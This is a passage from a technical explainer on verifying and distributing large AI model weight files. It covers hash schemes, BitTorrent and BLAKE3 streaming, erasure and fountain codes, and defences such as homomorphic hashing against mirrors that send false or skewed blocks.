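If the publisher signs the SHA-256 digests of the model's files, a downloader can check a copy from any source, including a USB stick, with a program that comes with most computers. But the signature doesn't cover the Xet hash that the hub returned, so it can't authenticate any chunk until the whole file has arrived. If the publisher signs the Xet hash, a client with the chunk list can reject a false chunk at once, but checking the signed hash requires software that exactly follows Xet's rules for cutting files into chunks and grouping them. Denis allows for future versions with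 other hash functions or chunk sizes, and Xet's file formats do not record which version applies, so the signed statement should name the version.

The simplest solution is to sign both hashes in one statement. The publisher must compute them from the same copy of the file. Otherwise the signature could cover two different files, and downloaders would get one or the other depending on which hash their software checked.

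### BitTorrent and BLAKE3 streaming

BitTorrent, the best-known system for sharing files between peers, has checked downloads piece by piece since 2001. The table compares its scheme with others on the example model, treated as one 140 GB file.

| Scheme | Smallest part that a downloader can check alone | Extra hash data |
|---|---|---|
| One SHA-256 digest | The whole file | 32 bytes |
| Xet, as documented | The whole file | 32 bytes |
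| BitTorrent version 1, 16 MiB pieces | 16 MiB | 167 KB |
| BitTorrent version 2, 16 MiB pieces | 16 KiB | 267 KB, plus 33 KB for each piece that fails |
| BLAKE3 streaming, 16 KiB groups | 16 KiB | 547 MB |

BitTorrent version 1 uses a flat list of hashes. The person who creates a torrent cuts the files into pieces, hashes each with SHA-1, and puts the hashes in a description of the torrent. The SHA-1 hash of that description, the infohash, identifies the torrent. A magnet link is a short link that contains the infohash. Given this link, a BitTorrent program gets the description from strangers, checks it against the infohash, and then checks every piece against the description.

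With 64 KiB pieces, the list of hashes for the example model would take up 43 MB, so people who share large files choose much bigger pieces. Bigger pieces make it harder to identify a peer that sends bad data. Programs request data in 16 KiB blocks, and the 1,024 blocks of a 16 MiB piece may come from dozens of peers, any of which could be responsible if the piece fails its check. Some programs download the piece again and, once it passes, compare the two copies to see which peers sent the bad blocks.

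Version 2 replaces the list with a Merkle tree for each file, built with SHA-256 on 16 KiB blocks. A program can start with the hashes of whole pieces and, when a piece fails, request the 1,024 block hashes beneath it. After checking those against the piece's hash, it can identify the bad block. Because each file has its own root, a weight file has the same root in every version 2 torrent that includes it. In version 1, pieces run across file boundaries, so the same file can have different piece hashes in two torrents. Replacing SHA-1 with SHA-256 also protects against collisions prepared by the torrent's creator.

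BLAKE3 splits its input into chunks of 1,024 bytes and combines their hashes in a binary tree, whose root is the file's ordinary digest. A publisher who posts this digest therefore gives downloaders what they need to check individual chunks. In verified streaming, the sender starts with the two hashes just below the root. The receiver hashes them together and compares the result with the trusted digest. The sender then sends the two hashes below the left one, and so on down to the first chunk, before moving to the right. The receiver checks each hash and chunk as it arrives.

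Sending hashes for every 1,024 bytes would add about 6%, or 8.7 GB for the example model. Transfer programs usually stop higher up the tree and check 16 KiB at a time, which adds 0.4%. The sender and receiver can choose the piece size after the publisher has computed the digest, because the choice doesn't change the root. In BitTorrent version 1, by contrast, the infohash covers the piece size. A tree also lets many processor cores hash a single file in parallel.

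Xet uses BLAKE3, but its file hash doesn't support this kind of streaming. That hash is the root of a tree over Xet's own variable-size chunks, so it differs from the root BLAKE3 would compute over the whole file.

Mistral AI released its first model by peer-to-peer transfer in September 2023, posting a magnet link on its social media account. In March 2024, xAI put a magnet link to the 314 billion weights of Grok-1 on its GitHub page. Each link also served as a trusted digest, because it came from the company's own account and the peers who supplied the data could not change it. Anyone who copied the link from a forum post had to trust whoever wrote the post.

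Nous Research launched Psyche in 2025 to train models on computers across the internet. The network moves data between participants with iroh, an open-source library that uses BLAKE3 streaming. The machines in a Dragonfly cluster usually belong to one owner, so accidental corruption is more likely than a peer deliberately sending bad data. On an open network such as INTELLECT-2's, peers may be malicious, so the piece hashes have to come from another source.

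If the last peer with a complete copy of a torrent disconnects, the remaining peers may together hold all but one chunk of the model. The tree contains that chunk's hash, so they could recognise the chunk if they found it, but they cannot reconstruct the data from the hash.

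## Rebuilding a file from partial copies with erasure codes

Peers could recover one missing chunk if the publisher had sent out a little extra data beforehand. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, so XORing a string with itself gives all zeros. Suppose the publisher had XORed all 2.14 million chunks of the example model into one extra 64 KiB chunk. XORing this extra chunk with every chunk the peers still have cancels those chunks and leaves the missing one. This can recover any one missing chunk, but not two.

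An erasure code can recover a file even when many blocks are lost. It turns k blocks into n blocks, and any large enough selection of the n restores the original k. An erasure is a block that never arrived, and the downloader knows which blocks are missing. Blocks that arrive with the wrong contents are harder to handle, so we assume for now that every mirror is honest. A mirror may be slow, hold only part of the file or lose data on the way, but every block that arrives is correct.

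### Any four of seven blocks

With Reed–Solomon codes, which Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon published in 1960, any k of the n blocks are enough to rebuild the file. The calculation can be done by hand for k = 4 and n = 7. In this example, each block is a whole number from 0 to 10, and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The file is 2, 7, 1, 8.

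Exactly one polynomial of degree three or less takes the values 2, 7, 1 and 8 at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The publisher extends the file with the polynomial's values at 5, 6 and 7. Nobody has to find the polynomial itself, because any five consecutive values obey the rule v5 = 4·v4 − 6·v3 + 4·v2 − v1:

- Block 5 is 4×8 − 6×1 + 4×7 − 2 = 52, which leaves a remainder of 8.
- Block 6 is 4×8 − 6×8 + 4×1 − 7 = −19, which leaves 3.
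- Block 7 is 4×3 − 6×8 + 4×8 − 1 = −5, which leaves 6.

Now suppose that mirror A sends blocks 4 and 5 and goes offline, B has only block 6, and C has only block 7. The downloader holds 8, 8, 3, 6 and none of the first three blocks. The rule also works backwards:

- Block 3 is 4×8 − 6×8 + 4×3 − 6 = −10, which leaves 1.
- Block 2 is 4×1 − 6×8 + 4×8 − 3 = −15, which leaves 7.
- Block 1 is 4×7 − 6×1 + 4×8 − 8 = 46, which leaves 2.

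Any other four blocks also work, although the downloader has to solve a few equations if there are gaps between them. Two different polynomials of degree three or less agree in at most three places, so four values fit only one such polynomial. Three values fit eleven, one for each possible value of a fourth block, and the downloader cannot tell which is correct.

Real software does the same calculation for each byte position of much longer blocks, with 256 possible values instead of 11. This method doesn't scale to 2.14 million chunks. Mitzenmacher, in *Digital Fountains* (2004), explains that the number of possible values, usually 256 or 65,536, limits how many different blocks the code can make, and that standard decoding time grows with the square of k. A publisher can code the file in small groups instead, but then each group needs its own k blocks, so a downloader who receives blocks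 at random has to keep going until every group is complete.

### Fountain codes

A fountain code gives up the exact "any k" guarantee in return for fast decoding and a practically endless supply of coded blocks. The name comes from a comparison with filling a cup at a fountain, where it doesn't matter which drops land in the cup. LT codes, which Michael Luby published in 2002, make each coded block in three steps:

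1. Choose a number d, the block's degree, at random from a fixed distribution.
2. Choose d of the file's k blocks at random.
3. XOR them together.

The sender gives each coded block a number. The sender and receiver feed this number into the same pseudorandom generator, so the receiver can work out which blocks went into the XOR without the sender listing them.

Suppose the file has four blocks, a, b, c and d, and the downloader receives b, a⊕b, b⊕d and a⊕c⊕d. Since b is a plain copy, XORing it with a⊕b gives a, and XORing it with b⊕d gives d. XORing a and d with a⊕c⊕d then gives c. In this method, called peeling, the downloader repeatedly finds a coded block with one unknown, solves for it, and removes the solved block from all the others that contain it.

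Peeling can get stuck even when the coded blocks determine the file. For example, it can't start with a⊕b, b⊕c, a⊕b⊕c and c⊕d, because every block has at least two unknowns. But XORing a⊕b with a⊕b⊕c gives c, and the rest follows. According to the *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* (2026), decoders for Raptor codes, a later design, combine peeling with Gaussian elimination, the general method for solving such equations. No method can restore the file from a⊕b, b⊕c, a⊕c and d, because a⊕c is a⊕b XORed with b⊕c and so adds no information.

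Because of this repetition, a downloader usually needs slightly more than k coded blocks. If each coded block were the XOR of a random half of a large file's blocks, exactly k of them would be enough only 29% of the time. Each extra block would roughly halve the chance of failure.

The distribution of degrees must include some plain copies, so that peeling can start, and enough larger combinations to reach every part of the file. *Rateless Codes and Big Downloads* (Maymounkov and Mazières, 2003) gives a formula for the distribution in Online codes. With the settings used in *On-the-Fly Verification of Rateless Erasure Codes for Efficient Content Distribution* (Krohn, Freedman and Mazières, 2004), about 1% of coded blocks are plain copies, half combine two blocks, a sixth combine three, and a few combine up to about 2,100. The average degree is 8.17.

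With an average degree that low, the coded blocks leave out some original blocks entirely. If k coded blocks have an average degree of g, a given original block appears in none of them with probability of about e^−g. For a file of 2.14 million chunks, LT codes need an average degree of at least 14.6, the natural logarithm of 2.14 million, or some chunks will probably be missing. Raptor and Online codes avoid this requirement by first adding a few auxiliary blocks to the file with an ordinary erasure code, about 1.5% in Krohn and colleagues' settings. The fountain code then has to recover only 99.5% of the blocks, and the auxiliary blocks supply the rest. Maymounkov and Mazières report that, for files of as few as 1,000 blocks, 3% extra data reduced the chance of failure to one in 100 million.

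RaptorQ, the version that became an internet standard, needs even less. It supplements XOR with some arithmetic on 256 values, which makes accidental repetition much rarer. In *RaptorQ Forward Error Correction Scheme for Object Delivery*, Luby, Shokrollahi and colleagues (2011) set limits on how often a decoder may fail when the coded blocks that arrive are a random selection:

| Coded blocks received | Highest permitted failure rate |
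|---|---|
| k | 1 in 100 |
| k + 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| k + 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A RaptorQ block is smaller than 64 KiB, and the code handles at most 56,403 blocks at a time, so the example model would need 38 separately coded parts. With exactly k blocks for each part, the chance that all 38 decode could be as low as 68%. With two extra blocks per part, the chance that any part fails to decode is at most 1 in 26,000. The extra blocks add about 5 MB to a 140 GB download.

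A downloader can recover very little of a fountain-coded file until the download is nearly complete. Krohn and colleagues measured this with Online codes on a file of 10,000 blocks. A receiver with 9,000 coded blocks could recover 6.8% of the file, and one with 10,000 could recover 30%. With plain chunks, a receiver with 90% of the data has 90% of the file, which is useful when a machine needs only some of a model's layers. RaptorQ reduces the problem by including the original blocks in what it sends, so a receiver that gets most of them has most of the file immediately.

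### Downloading from several mirrors at once

In *Accessing Multiple Mirror Sites in Parallel*, Byers, Luby and Mitzenmacher (1999) wanted to let a client download one file from several mirrors with as little communication as possible. If the client requests the first half from mirror A and the second half from mirror B, and A is twice as fast, A finishes while B still has half of its share to send. The client then has to ask A to take over part of what remains. If the speeds keep changing, the client may have to do this several times, and lost packets complicate each new arrangement.

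The client could also divide the file into, say, ten blocks and request another block from each mirror whenever that mirror finishes one. Smaller blocks balance the load better but require more requests. Byers and colleagues expected these problems to grow with the number of mirrors. For exactly two mirrors, they suggest having one send from the beginning of the file and the other from the end.

Their own protocol needs no requests between connecting and disconnecting:

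1. Every mirror encodes the file with the same Tornado code, a fast XOR code that makes a fixed number of coded packets. A file of k packets becomes c × k packets, where c is the stretch factor.
2. Each mirror sends the coded packets in its own random order.
3. The client collects packets from all the mirrors until it can decode the file, then disconnects.

The extra traffic arises because a client needs, on average, about 5.5% more than k different packets to decode this Tornado code, and because the mirrors sometimes send the same packet. To estimate the duplicates, suppose each of i equally fast mirrors sends z of the n coded packets. The probability that a given packet is missing from one mirror's batch is 1 − z/n, and the probability that it is missing from every batch is (1 − z/n)^i. The client can stop when the latter equals the share of packets it can do without, which is 1 − 1.055/c,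 where c = n/k. Solving for z shows that the total traffic, as a multiple of the file's size, is i × c × (1 − (1 − 1.055/c)^(1/i)).

Byers and colleagues simulated a file of 1,000 packets, and the results matched this formula to the nearest thousandth. With a stretch factor of 4, using two mirrors instead of one almost halved the download time but added about 14% extra traffic. Using four mirrors almost halved the time again and raised the extra traffic to about 18%. With a stretch factor of 2, four mirrors caused 37% extra traffic. These figures are for equally fast mirrors, which is the worst case because duplicates are then most common.

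### The cost of duplicate blocks

Krohn and colleagues give a simpler estimate for a downloader who receives blocks at random from a fixed set. A code of rate r turns a file of k blocks into k/r coded blocks. When the downloader holds j of them, the next one is new with probability 1 − j × r/k. The average waits for k new blocks add up to −(k/r) × ln(1 − r) blocks. The extra download, as a share of the file, is therefore −(1/r) × ln(1 − r) − 1.

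| Rate | Full set of coded blocks for the example model | Extra download | In gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 280 GB | 39% | 54 |
| 1/4 | 560 GB | 15% | 21 |
| 1/8 | 1.12 TB | 6.8% | 9.6 |
| 1/16 | 2.24 TB | 3.3% | 4.6 |
| 1/32 | 4.48 TB | 1.6% | 2.2 |

The estimate assumes an ideal code, which needs exactly k different blocks to rebuild the file. For such a code, Byers and colleagues' formula gives the same figures when there are very many mirrors. With only four mirrors, the extra traffic at rate 1/2 is 27% instead of 39%, because no mirror sends the same block twice.

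Without an erasure code, a downloader who received random chunks of the example model would need about 2.1 TB, or 15 times the model's size, to collect every chunk at least once.

A Tornado code with a very low rate makes duplicates rare, but Mitzenmacher notes that the time and memory it requires grow with the total number of coded blocks. Fountain codes avoid this trade-off because mirrors can generate coded blocks as needed, and two mirrors that number their blocks differently will almost never send the same one.

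### Do model downloads need erasure codes?

The argument for coded downloads depends on messages from the downloader to the mirrors being a significant burden, which is no longer true of ordinary downloads, if it ever was. Ordinary web servers let a client request any range of bytes from a file. With 16 MiB pieces, the example model takes about 8,300 requests, or roughly 8 MB of outgoing traffic at a kilobyte each. The downloader keeps a list of missing pieces and asks each mirror for another one shortly before it finishes the last, so faster mirrors supply more pieces. Near the end, it can request the remaining pieces from several mirrors at once and keep whichever copies arrive first, which might waste 50 MB with three mirrors.

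The 1999 protocol would waste about 19 GB with two mirrors and a stretch factor of 4. RaptorQ would waste only 5 MB, but its mirrors would need special software, since a standard web server can't compute coded blocks. A mirror that uses the Online code above must also read an average of eight blocks of the file to make one coded block, or hold many unfinished coded blocks in memory while it reads through the file. Krohn and colleagues' encoder took the second approach and produced about 21 MB per second on 2004 hardware, less than a fifth of what a one-gigabit connection can carry.

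BitTorrent hands out blocks on request among dozens of peers, although Byers and colleagues, writing two years before it appeared, feared that this might not scale to many senders. They also assumed that the routes from the mirrors share no bottleneck. If the downloader's own connection is the slowest link, extra mirrors don't help, and 14% more traffic lengthens a 19-minute download to 21 minutes.

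Current systems for moving weights generally send uncoded pieces. Dragonfly, which CNCF says can now download from both Hugging Face and ModelScope, shares such pieces between machines. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software in which several machines simultaneously write new weights directly into the memory of the machines that will use them. Each sender follows a plan made in advance for which shards to write where, so the machines don't need to renegotiate. No widely used program for downloading model weights from several mirrors appears to use erasure codes.

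#### Broadcasts to many receivers

Erasure codes also help when one sender transmits to many receivers at once. Suppose a sender broadcasts the example model to 1,000 machines and each loses a random 1% of the chunks. Almost every chunk is missing from at least one machine, so the sender has to repeat nearly the whole model. Further repeats bring the total to about 2.1 times the model's size. With a fountain code, the sender transmits only about 1% more than the model, because any new coded block can replace any lost one.

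*Rateless Coding for Efficient Model Broadcast in Federated Learning* (Qin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to devices that train a shared model and receive each new version by radio. The paper simulates ten rounds with ResNet-18, a small image classifier, over links that lose about a tenth of the transmission slots. With three devices, its Raptor-based method needed 67 transmitted symbols per weight, compared with 250 for a conventional code with retransmission. With five or seven devices, the number for the Raptor-based method hardly changed, while the number for the conventional code rose.

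Part of the saving comes from each device using its own copy of the model to predict the new weights. Without this help, the Raptor method needed 100 symbols per weight. The method also rounds the weights and tolerates some errors, so the devices end up with slightly different models, none of which would match a digest of the original. That is acceptable during this kind of training but wouldn't work for a publisher's release, for which RaptorQ could broadcast exact copies.

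Few downloads are broadcasts, however. Mitzenmacher wrote in 2004 that multicast, which lets one internet transmission reach many receivers, had never caught on, and that this had left fountain codes without their main application. He also blamed patents and the lack of free software. Those two obstacles have since shrunk. The *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* lists open-source versions of RaptorQ in Java and Rust, and the patents he listed are old enough to have expired, although newer codes may have newer patents.

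#### Peers with partial copies

Codes can also help peers who exchange data before any of them has the whole file. Two peers who each hold a random 60% of a file's chunks have only 84% of the file between them. If each instead holds coded blocks totaling 60% of the file's size, and all the blocks are different, they have 120% between them and can almost certainly rebuild the file.

Maymounkov and Mazières also hoped to send fewer messages. In their scheme, each peer describes what it has as a short list of block sequences and its position in each, which in their experience always fitted in one network packet. This saves little today, because a list with one bit for each 16 MiB piece of the example model is about a kilobyte. BitTorrent programs also reduce overlap by requesting the rarest pieces first. The lasting advantage of coding is that no particular block is essential, so the departure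 of one peer can't remove the only copy of something everyone else needs.

#### Peers that soon disconnect

Suppose a publisher can upload only 1.3 times the model's size, split evenly among ten peers, before going offline, and two of the peers then leave. If the publisher sent every chunk once and 30% of them a second time, about 15% of the chunks are permanently lost. If it instead sent each peer a different set of RaptorQ blocks, the remaining eight peers together hold 1.04 times the model's size in blocks and can rebuild the whole file.

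The same reasoning applies to machines that fail during training. Qi, Li and colleagues note in *ECCHECK* (2025) that the training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days. They store recent checkpoints in the main memory of the training machines, protected by a Reed–Solomon code. In their example, four machines each have room for twice their own share of a checkpoint. If the machines form pairs and copy each other's shares, the checkpoint is lost when both members of a pair fail, whereas with the code it survives the failure of any two machines. Qi and colleagues report saving checkpoints up to 5.2 times faster and recovering up to 13.9 times faster than with remote storage. These speeds come largely from using memory instead of distant disks, while the code lets the system survive more combinations of failures with the same amount of memory.

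Erasure codes don't solve every problem with unreliable peers. *Agora* (2026) describes a system in which volunteers train a model together and regularly average their weights. If a machine computing part of the average disconnects, that part is lost. The system therefore gives this job only to its developers' own machines, which have reliable connections. An erasure code on the volunteers' weights couldn't supply the missing part, because each volunteer has different weights and the average doesn't exist until a machine has computed it.

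### What a successful decode guarantees

If the downloader has enough coded blocks, all made from the same input with the same code and settings, the decoder returns exactly that input. With a fountain code, a given number of blocks is enough only with some probability. With too few, the decoder can't finish, but it doesn't produce a wrong file. Decoding doesn't verify who the senders are or whether they started with the right file.

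Even honest mirrors can supply blocks from different versions of a file, which then decode incorrectly. Suppose the publisher changes the four-block file from 2, 7, 1, 8 to 2, 7, 1, 9, and mirror B has the new version while A still has the old one. B's blocks 5, 6 and 7 are now 1, 2 and 4. A downloader who gets blocks 4 and 5 from A and blocks 6 and 7 from B holds 8, 8, 2, 4, which decode to 8, 0, 10, 8. Neither mirror has that file, but the decoder can't detect the error because any four numbers decode to something. Mixing uncoded blocks from the two mirrors would have produced one of the two real versions, since they differ in only one block.

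Mirrors can prevent such accidents by labelling each coded block with its source file's digest. Luby and colleagues also recommend checking the decoded file's SHA-256 digest, and a signature that shows who sent it, before using the file. Checking the model against a trusted digest would reveal the mix-up, but only after the whole download.

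## Detecting false data in coded downloads

Suppose mirror E's operator sends a false coded block on purpose. Take a file of four blocks, a = 0011, b = 0101, c = 1001 and d = 1110, and a downloader who receives b, a⊕b, b⊕d and a⊕c⊕d. E supplies b with its last bit flipped, as 0100. The other three coded blocks are correct, and the downloader decodes as usual:

- XORing a⊕b with the false b gives 0010 for a, instead of 0011.
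- XORing b⊕d with the false b gives 1111 for d, instead of 1110.
- XORing a⊕c⊕d with the false a and the false d gives 1001 for c, which is right only because the two errors cancel.

One false block has spoiled three of the four. Reed–Solomon codes are worse in this respect, because one false value among the four that a downloader decodes from makes every block that did not arrive come out wrong. The false value produces a different polynomial of degree three or less, which agrees with the correct one at the three true values and so differs from it everywhere else.

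With the 140 GB example model, the downloader would finish decoding the file before finding that its digest doesn't match. The decoded file doesn't show which of the 2.14 million coded blocks was false or who sent it. Sending false blocks to corrupt a download is called a pollution attack. People have had reasons to try similar attacks before. Chen, Lua and colleagues (2011), in *Green*, cite measurements of KaZaA, an early file-sharing program, that found bad data in more than half of the copies of popular songs.

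### Correcting errors without hashes

A decoder can find false blocks by itself if it has enough extra blocks. The Reed–Solomon example in the last section turned the file 2, 7, 1, 8 into seven blocks: 2, 7, 1, 8, 8, 3, 6. Suppose E's operator changes the second block to 9. The true file still matches six of the seven received blocks. The coded version of any other file agrees with the true file's coded version in at most three places, so it can match at most four received blocks, those three and the false one. The downloader can therefore recover the true file by picking the file with the most matches.

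The decoder cannot reliably correct two false blocks. If the operator changes blocks 4 and 5 to 9 and 1, the downloader holds 2, 7, 1, 9, 1, 3, 6. The true file matches five of these blocks, but so does the file 2, 7, 1, 9, whose coded version is 2, 7, 1, 9, 1, 2, 4. If the operator also changes block 6 to 2, the wrong file matches six blocks and the true file only four, so the decoder returns the wrong file without reporting an error.

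The coded versions of two different files differ in at least n − k + 1 of their n blocks. If s blocks are missing, they still differ in at least n − k + 1 − s of the rest. The true file remains the closest match as long as the number of false blocks, e, is less than half of n − k + 1 − s. This means that 2e + s can be at most n − k, so each false block counts as much toward the limit as two missing ones. For k = 4 and n = 7 the limit is three, so the downloader can correct one false block and also do without one missing block.

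A downloader who can recognise false blocks by their hashes can discard them and treat them as missing. With the same seven blocks, the downloader can then recover the file when up to three are false, instead of at most one.

Networks that rely on correction have a similar limit. If a network can carry C packets per unit of time and an attacker injects z of them, correction leaves a usable rate of C − 2z, according to a result cited in the discussion of *Faster block/blob propagation in Ethereum*, a proposal by the developer Potuz for spreading data through the Ethereum blockchain. Honest packets therefore have to outnumber false ones. The participant who cites the result doubts that this holds on an open network, where honest computers try to send as little as possible and attackers can send as much as they like. Model downloads have the same problem, since E's operator can open more mirrors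 at little cost.

### Three attacks on a coded download

Krohn and colleagues describe three ways to attack people who download fountain-coded files from strangers.

- Mislabelled content: the downloader looks up a file by name and receives the hash of a different file. Every later check then passes.
- Bogus blocks: a mirror sends blocks that are not combinations of the expected file's blocks. This is the pollution attack.
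- Skewed choice: a mirror sends genuine coded blocks but picks them so that decoding fails.

In an earlier draft, Krohn and colleagues listed wasted bandwidth as a separate attack, because a downloader who can reject all false blocks after decoding has still spent days receiving them.

They set mislabelling aside and assume that the downloader has the right hash from a trusted source. The hash also has to cover the whole file. Chen and colleagues point out that KaZaA's hash function read only a fraction of each file, so attackers could alter the rest without changing the identifier.

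To guard against false blocks, the publisher could hash the file's original blocks and build a Merkle tree over them. The decoder checks each original block against the tree as soon as it recovers it. If the block fails, the coded block it came from was false, and the decoder discards that coded block. The decoder combines coded blocks only with blocks that have already passed, so false data can't spread as it did in the XOR example.

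This protects the file, but false data can still waste the downloader's time, because the decoder can't check a block before recovering it, and with a fountain code it recovers most blocks only at the very end. By Krohn and colleagues' measurements, a downloader who had received 126 GB of coded blocks for the example model could have checked less than 10 GB.

### Hashing the coded blocks in advance

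The publisher could instead hash the coded blocks, so that the downloader can check each one on arrival. But a hash tree has a fixed set of leaves, so the publisher has to decide in advance how many coded blocks will exist, then generate and hash them all. Mirrors can send only blocks from that set, which means the code is no longer rateless.

A large set of coded blocks takes a lot of work to prepare, and a small one leads to duplicates. At rate 1/16, random duplicates add 4.6 GB to the download of the example model, and the SHA-256 hashes of the coded blocks take up another 1.1 GB with 64 KiB blocks. Krohn and colleagues estimated that a publisher's computer with 512 MB of spare memory would have to read a 1 GB file from disk 32 times to make all the coded blocks, which would take at least 566 seconds.

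The method suits codes with a small set of blocks. *Wireless Streamlet* (2026), a design for small devices that keep a shared ledger, uses a Raptor code to spread data over a known number of storage computers. The encoder hashes each coded block together with the data's identifier and the block's number, and the requester accepts a block only with a valid proof. Including the identifier and number prevents a storage computer from passing off a genuine block from other data or another position. *Monotone Erasure Codes* (2026) replaces a list of all the fragments' hashes with a tree root and a short proof, so each message in a system of 1,000 servers carries 11 hashes instead of 1,000.

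### A hash that can be added up

Krohn and colleagues used a homomorphic hash so that hashing the file once would be enough to check any coded block made from it. With this kind of hash, a downloader can compute the hash of a sum of blocks from the hashes of the individual blocks.

They treat each 16 KB block as a list of 512 numbers and add blocks number by number, modulo a prime q, instead of XORing them. The system also needs a larger prime p, chosen so that q divides p − 1, and 512 public numbers g₁ to g₅₁₂ that give 1 when raised to the power q modulo p. The hash of a block b made of numbers b₁, b₂ and so on is

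h(b) = g₁^b₁ × g₂^b₂ × … × g₅₁₂^b₅₁₂ mod p.

Multiplying two such hashes adds the exponents of each g, so g₁^b₁ × g₁^c₁ = g₁^(b₁+c₁), and likewise for the rest. Taking these sums modulo q doesn't change the result, because each g to the power q is 1. The product is therefore the hash of the block b + c, that is, h(b) × h(c) = h(b + c).

For example, let q = 11, p = 23, g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 3, with blocks of two numbers each. The block b = (2, 7) has the hash 2² × 3⁷ mod 23 = 8, and the block c = (1, 8) has the hash 2 × 3⁸ mod 23 = 12. The sum of the blocks is (3, 15), or (3, 4) modulo 11, and its hash is 2³ × 3⁴ mod 23 = 4. This equals the product of the two hashes, 8 × 12 mod 23 = 4.

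A downloader who trusts the hashes 8 and 12 can therefore check a coded block sent as b + c without having b or c. If E's operator sends (3, 5) instead, the downloader computes a hash of 12, not the expected 4, and rejects the block.

With numbers this small, the operator could cheat. Since 2⁸ is 3 modulo 23, the second base is a power of the first, and the operator can change both numbers in a block without changing its hash. The block (2, 0), for example, also hashes to 4 and would pass. Finding the exponent that turns one base into another is the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody was known to be able to solve at the sizes Krohn and colleagues chose, 1,024 bits for p and 257 for q. They prove that anyone who can find two blocks with the same hash can also solve this problem. Standards bodies have since retired 1,024-bit primes for such uses, so a modern version would need a larger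 p.

#### Who chooses the bases

In Krohn and colleagues' global version, everyone uses the same bases, which a public procedure derives from a seed so that nobody knows how the bases are related. Hashing is very slow in this version. Their test computer took 0.42 seconds per block, or about six weeks for the example model, though they expected that using more memory would make it four times faster.

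In the other version, each publisher makes its own bases by raising one secret number to secret powers. Because the publisher knows the powers, it can do most of the computation with ordinary multiplication and needs only one large exponentiation per block. Each block takes 1.39 milliseconds, so the example model takes a little over three hours.

Krohn and colleagues warn that the publisher must keep these numbers secret, because anyone who knows them can make different blocks with the same hash. The publisher can do this too, so a company could show auditors one model and ship another with the same homomorphic hash, which SHA-256 would prevent. A downloader who worries about this should ask for shared bases, or for an ordinary digest in addition to the homomorphic hash.

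### Checking in batches

A downloader who checks blocks one at a time has to do the slow calculation for each, since the publisher's shortcut is secret. Krohn and colleagues measured 0.43 seconds per block. They reduced this by checking 256 blocks together:

1. The software picks a random 32-bit number for each block.
2. It multiplies each block by its random number and adds up the results, which gives one combined block.
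3. It hashes the combined block. This is the slow step, and it now happens once per 256 blocks.
4. It works out from the publisher's list what hash each of the 256 blocks should have, raises each of these to the block's random number, and multiplies them all together.
5. It compares the two results.

Without the random numbers, E's operator could add 5 to a number in one block and subtract 5 from the corresponding number in another, and the errors would cancel in the sum. With them, once the random numbers for the other blocks are fixed, at most one value of a false block's random number makes the errors cancel. A bad batch therefore passes with a probability of at most one in 4.3 billion.

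A batch is 4 MB, so if it comes from a single mirror, a mirror sending false data can waste at most 4 MB of download before the check. The downloader can also fill a batch from several mirrors and sort the blocks by sender only if the batch fails the check.

Each 16 KB block has a 128-byte hash, so the list of hashes for the example model takes up 1.1 GB, and a malicious mirror could attack the download of the list itself. Krohn and colleagues hash this list the same way as the file, which gives a second list of about 8.5 MB, and then hash the second list to get a third of 67 KB. An ordinary hash reduces the third list to 20 bytes. The downloader uses the 20 bytes to check the third list, the third list to check the second, and the second to check the first. All the lists together add 0.79% to the download.

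### Speeds in 2004 and since

On a 3 GHz Pentium 4, batch checking ran at 7.62 MB per second, compared with 56.25 MB per second for SHA-1. Checking the example model would take about five hours, compared with 40 minutes using SHA-1. Krohn and colleagues considered this fast enough because a T1 line, a common business connection at the time, delivered only 0.186 MB per second. A one-gigabit connection is about 16 times faster than their check, so checking would now be slower than downloading unless it has sped up by a similar factor.

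Most of the newer figures come from blockchains. In *Faster block/blob propagation in Ethereum*, Potuz uses the same kind of hash, often called a Pedersen commitment, but computes it on an elliptic curve, where 32 bytes give better security than 128 bytes did in the older scheme. With 16 KB blocks, the hashes for the example model would shrink to about 270 MB. Potuz tested 118.75 KB of data split into ten chunks. One core of an Apple M4 Pro laptop checked a chunk in 2.7 milliseconds, and an older Intel laptop chip took 5.1 milliseconds.

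The Apple figure comes to about 4.4 MB per second. That is slower than the Pentium 4's batched rate, but Potuz checked chunks one at a time, and the Pentium managed only 0.038 MB per second that way. Batches should help a great deal here too. In the same benchmarks, combining the chunks that a computer holds takes about a quarter of a millisecond, so checking large batches might take less than a tenth of a millisecond per chunk. At that speed, one core would check an estimated 100 MB or more per second, roughly what a one-gigabit connection delivers.

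Slow checks also give an attacker a new way to waste the downloader's processor time. At a checking speed of 4.4 MB per second, a mirror that sends false chunks at 35 megabits per second keeps one core fully busy rejecting them. With SHA-256, the same core could reject false data faster than most connections deliver it. Krohn and colleagues propose disconnecting a mirror once it has sent more than a set number of bad blocks, but its operator can return under another name.

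### Genuine blocks, badly chosen

Homomorphic hashes don't prevent a mirror from sending a skewed selection of valid blocks. The mirror could leave out every block that is a plain copy of one chunk, so that peeling never starts, or every coded block that contains a particular chunk. Each block it sends passes the check, but the downloader never finishes. Krohn and colleagues point out that hashing coded blocks in advance has the same weakness.

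They considered making the mirror commit to a short seed that determines which blocks it will send. On a connection that loses packets, though, the mirror can selectively drop blocks and blame congestion. They thought it more promising for the downloader to simulate whether a normal stream of further blocks, added to those already received, would complete the file. If not, somebody has skewed the selection. They did not find a fast way to run this simulation and left the problem open.

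For ordinary downloads, the problem looks easier than feared. Web connections resend lost packets, so a mirror can't blame missing blocks on congestion. The downloader can request blocks by randomly chosen numbers, and a mirror that doesn't deliver them is refusing to serve. The request can be as short as a starting number and a count. The attack remains possible in a broadcast because receivers don't request blocks.

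### Peers that mix blocks without decoding

In network coding, a peer starts sending data before it has the whole file. It multiplies the coded blocks it holds by random numbers, adds them up and sends the result with the list of multipliers, which the receiver uses to work out how the block relates to the original ones. Peers that mix blocks this way rarely hold the same ones, but an honest peer that receives a false block mixes it into the blocks it sends and so spreads the damage.

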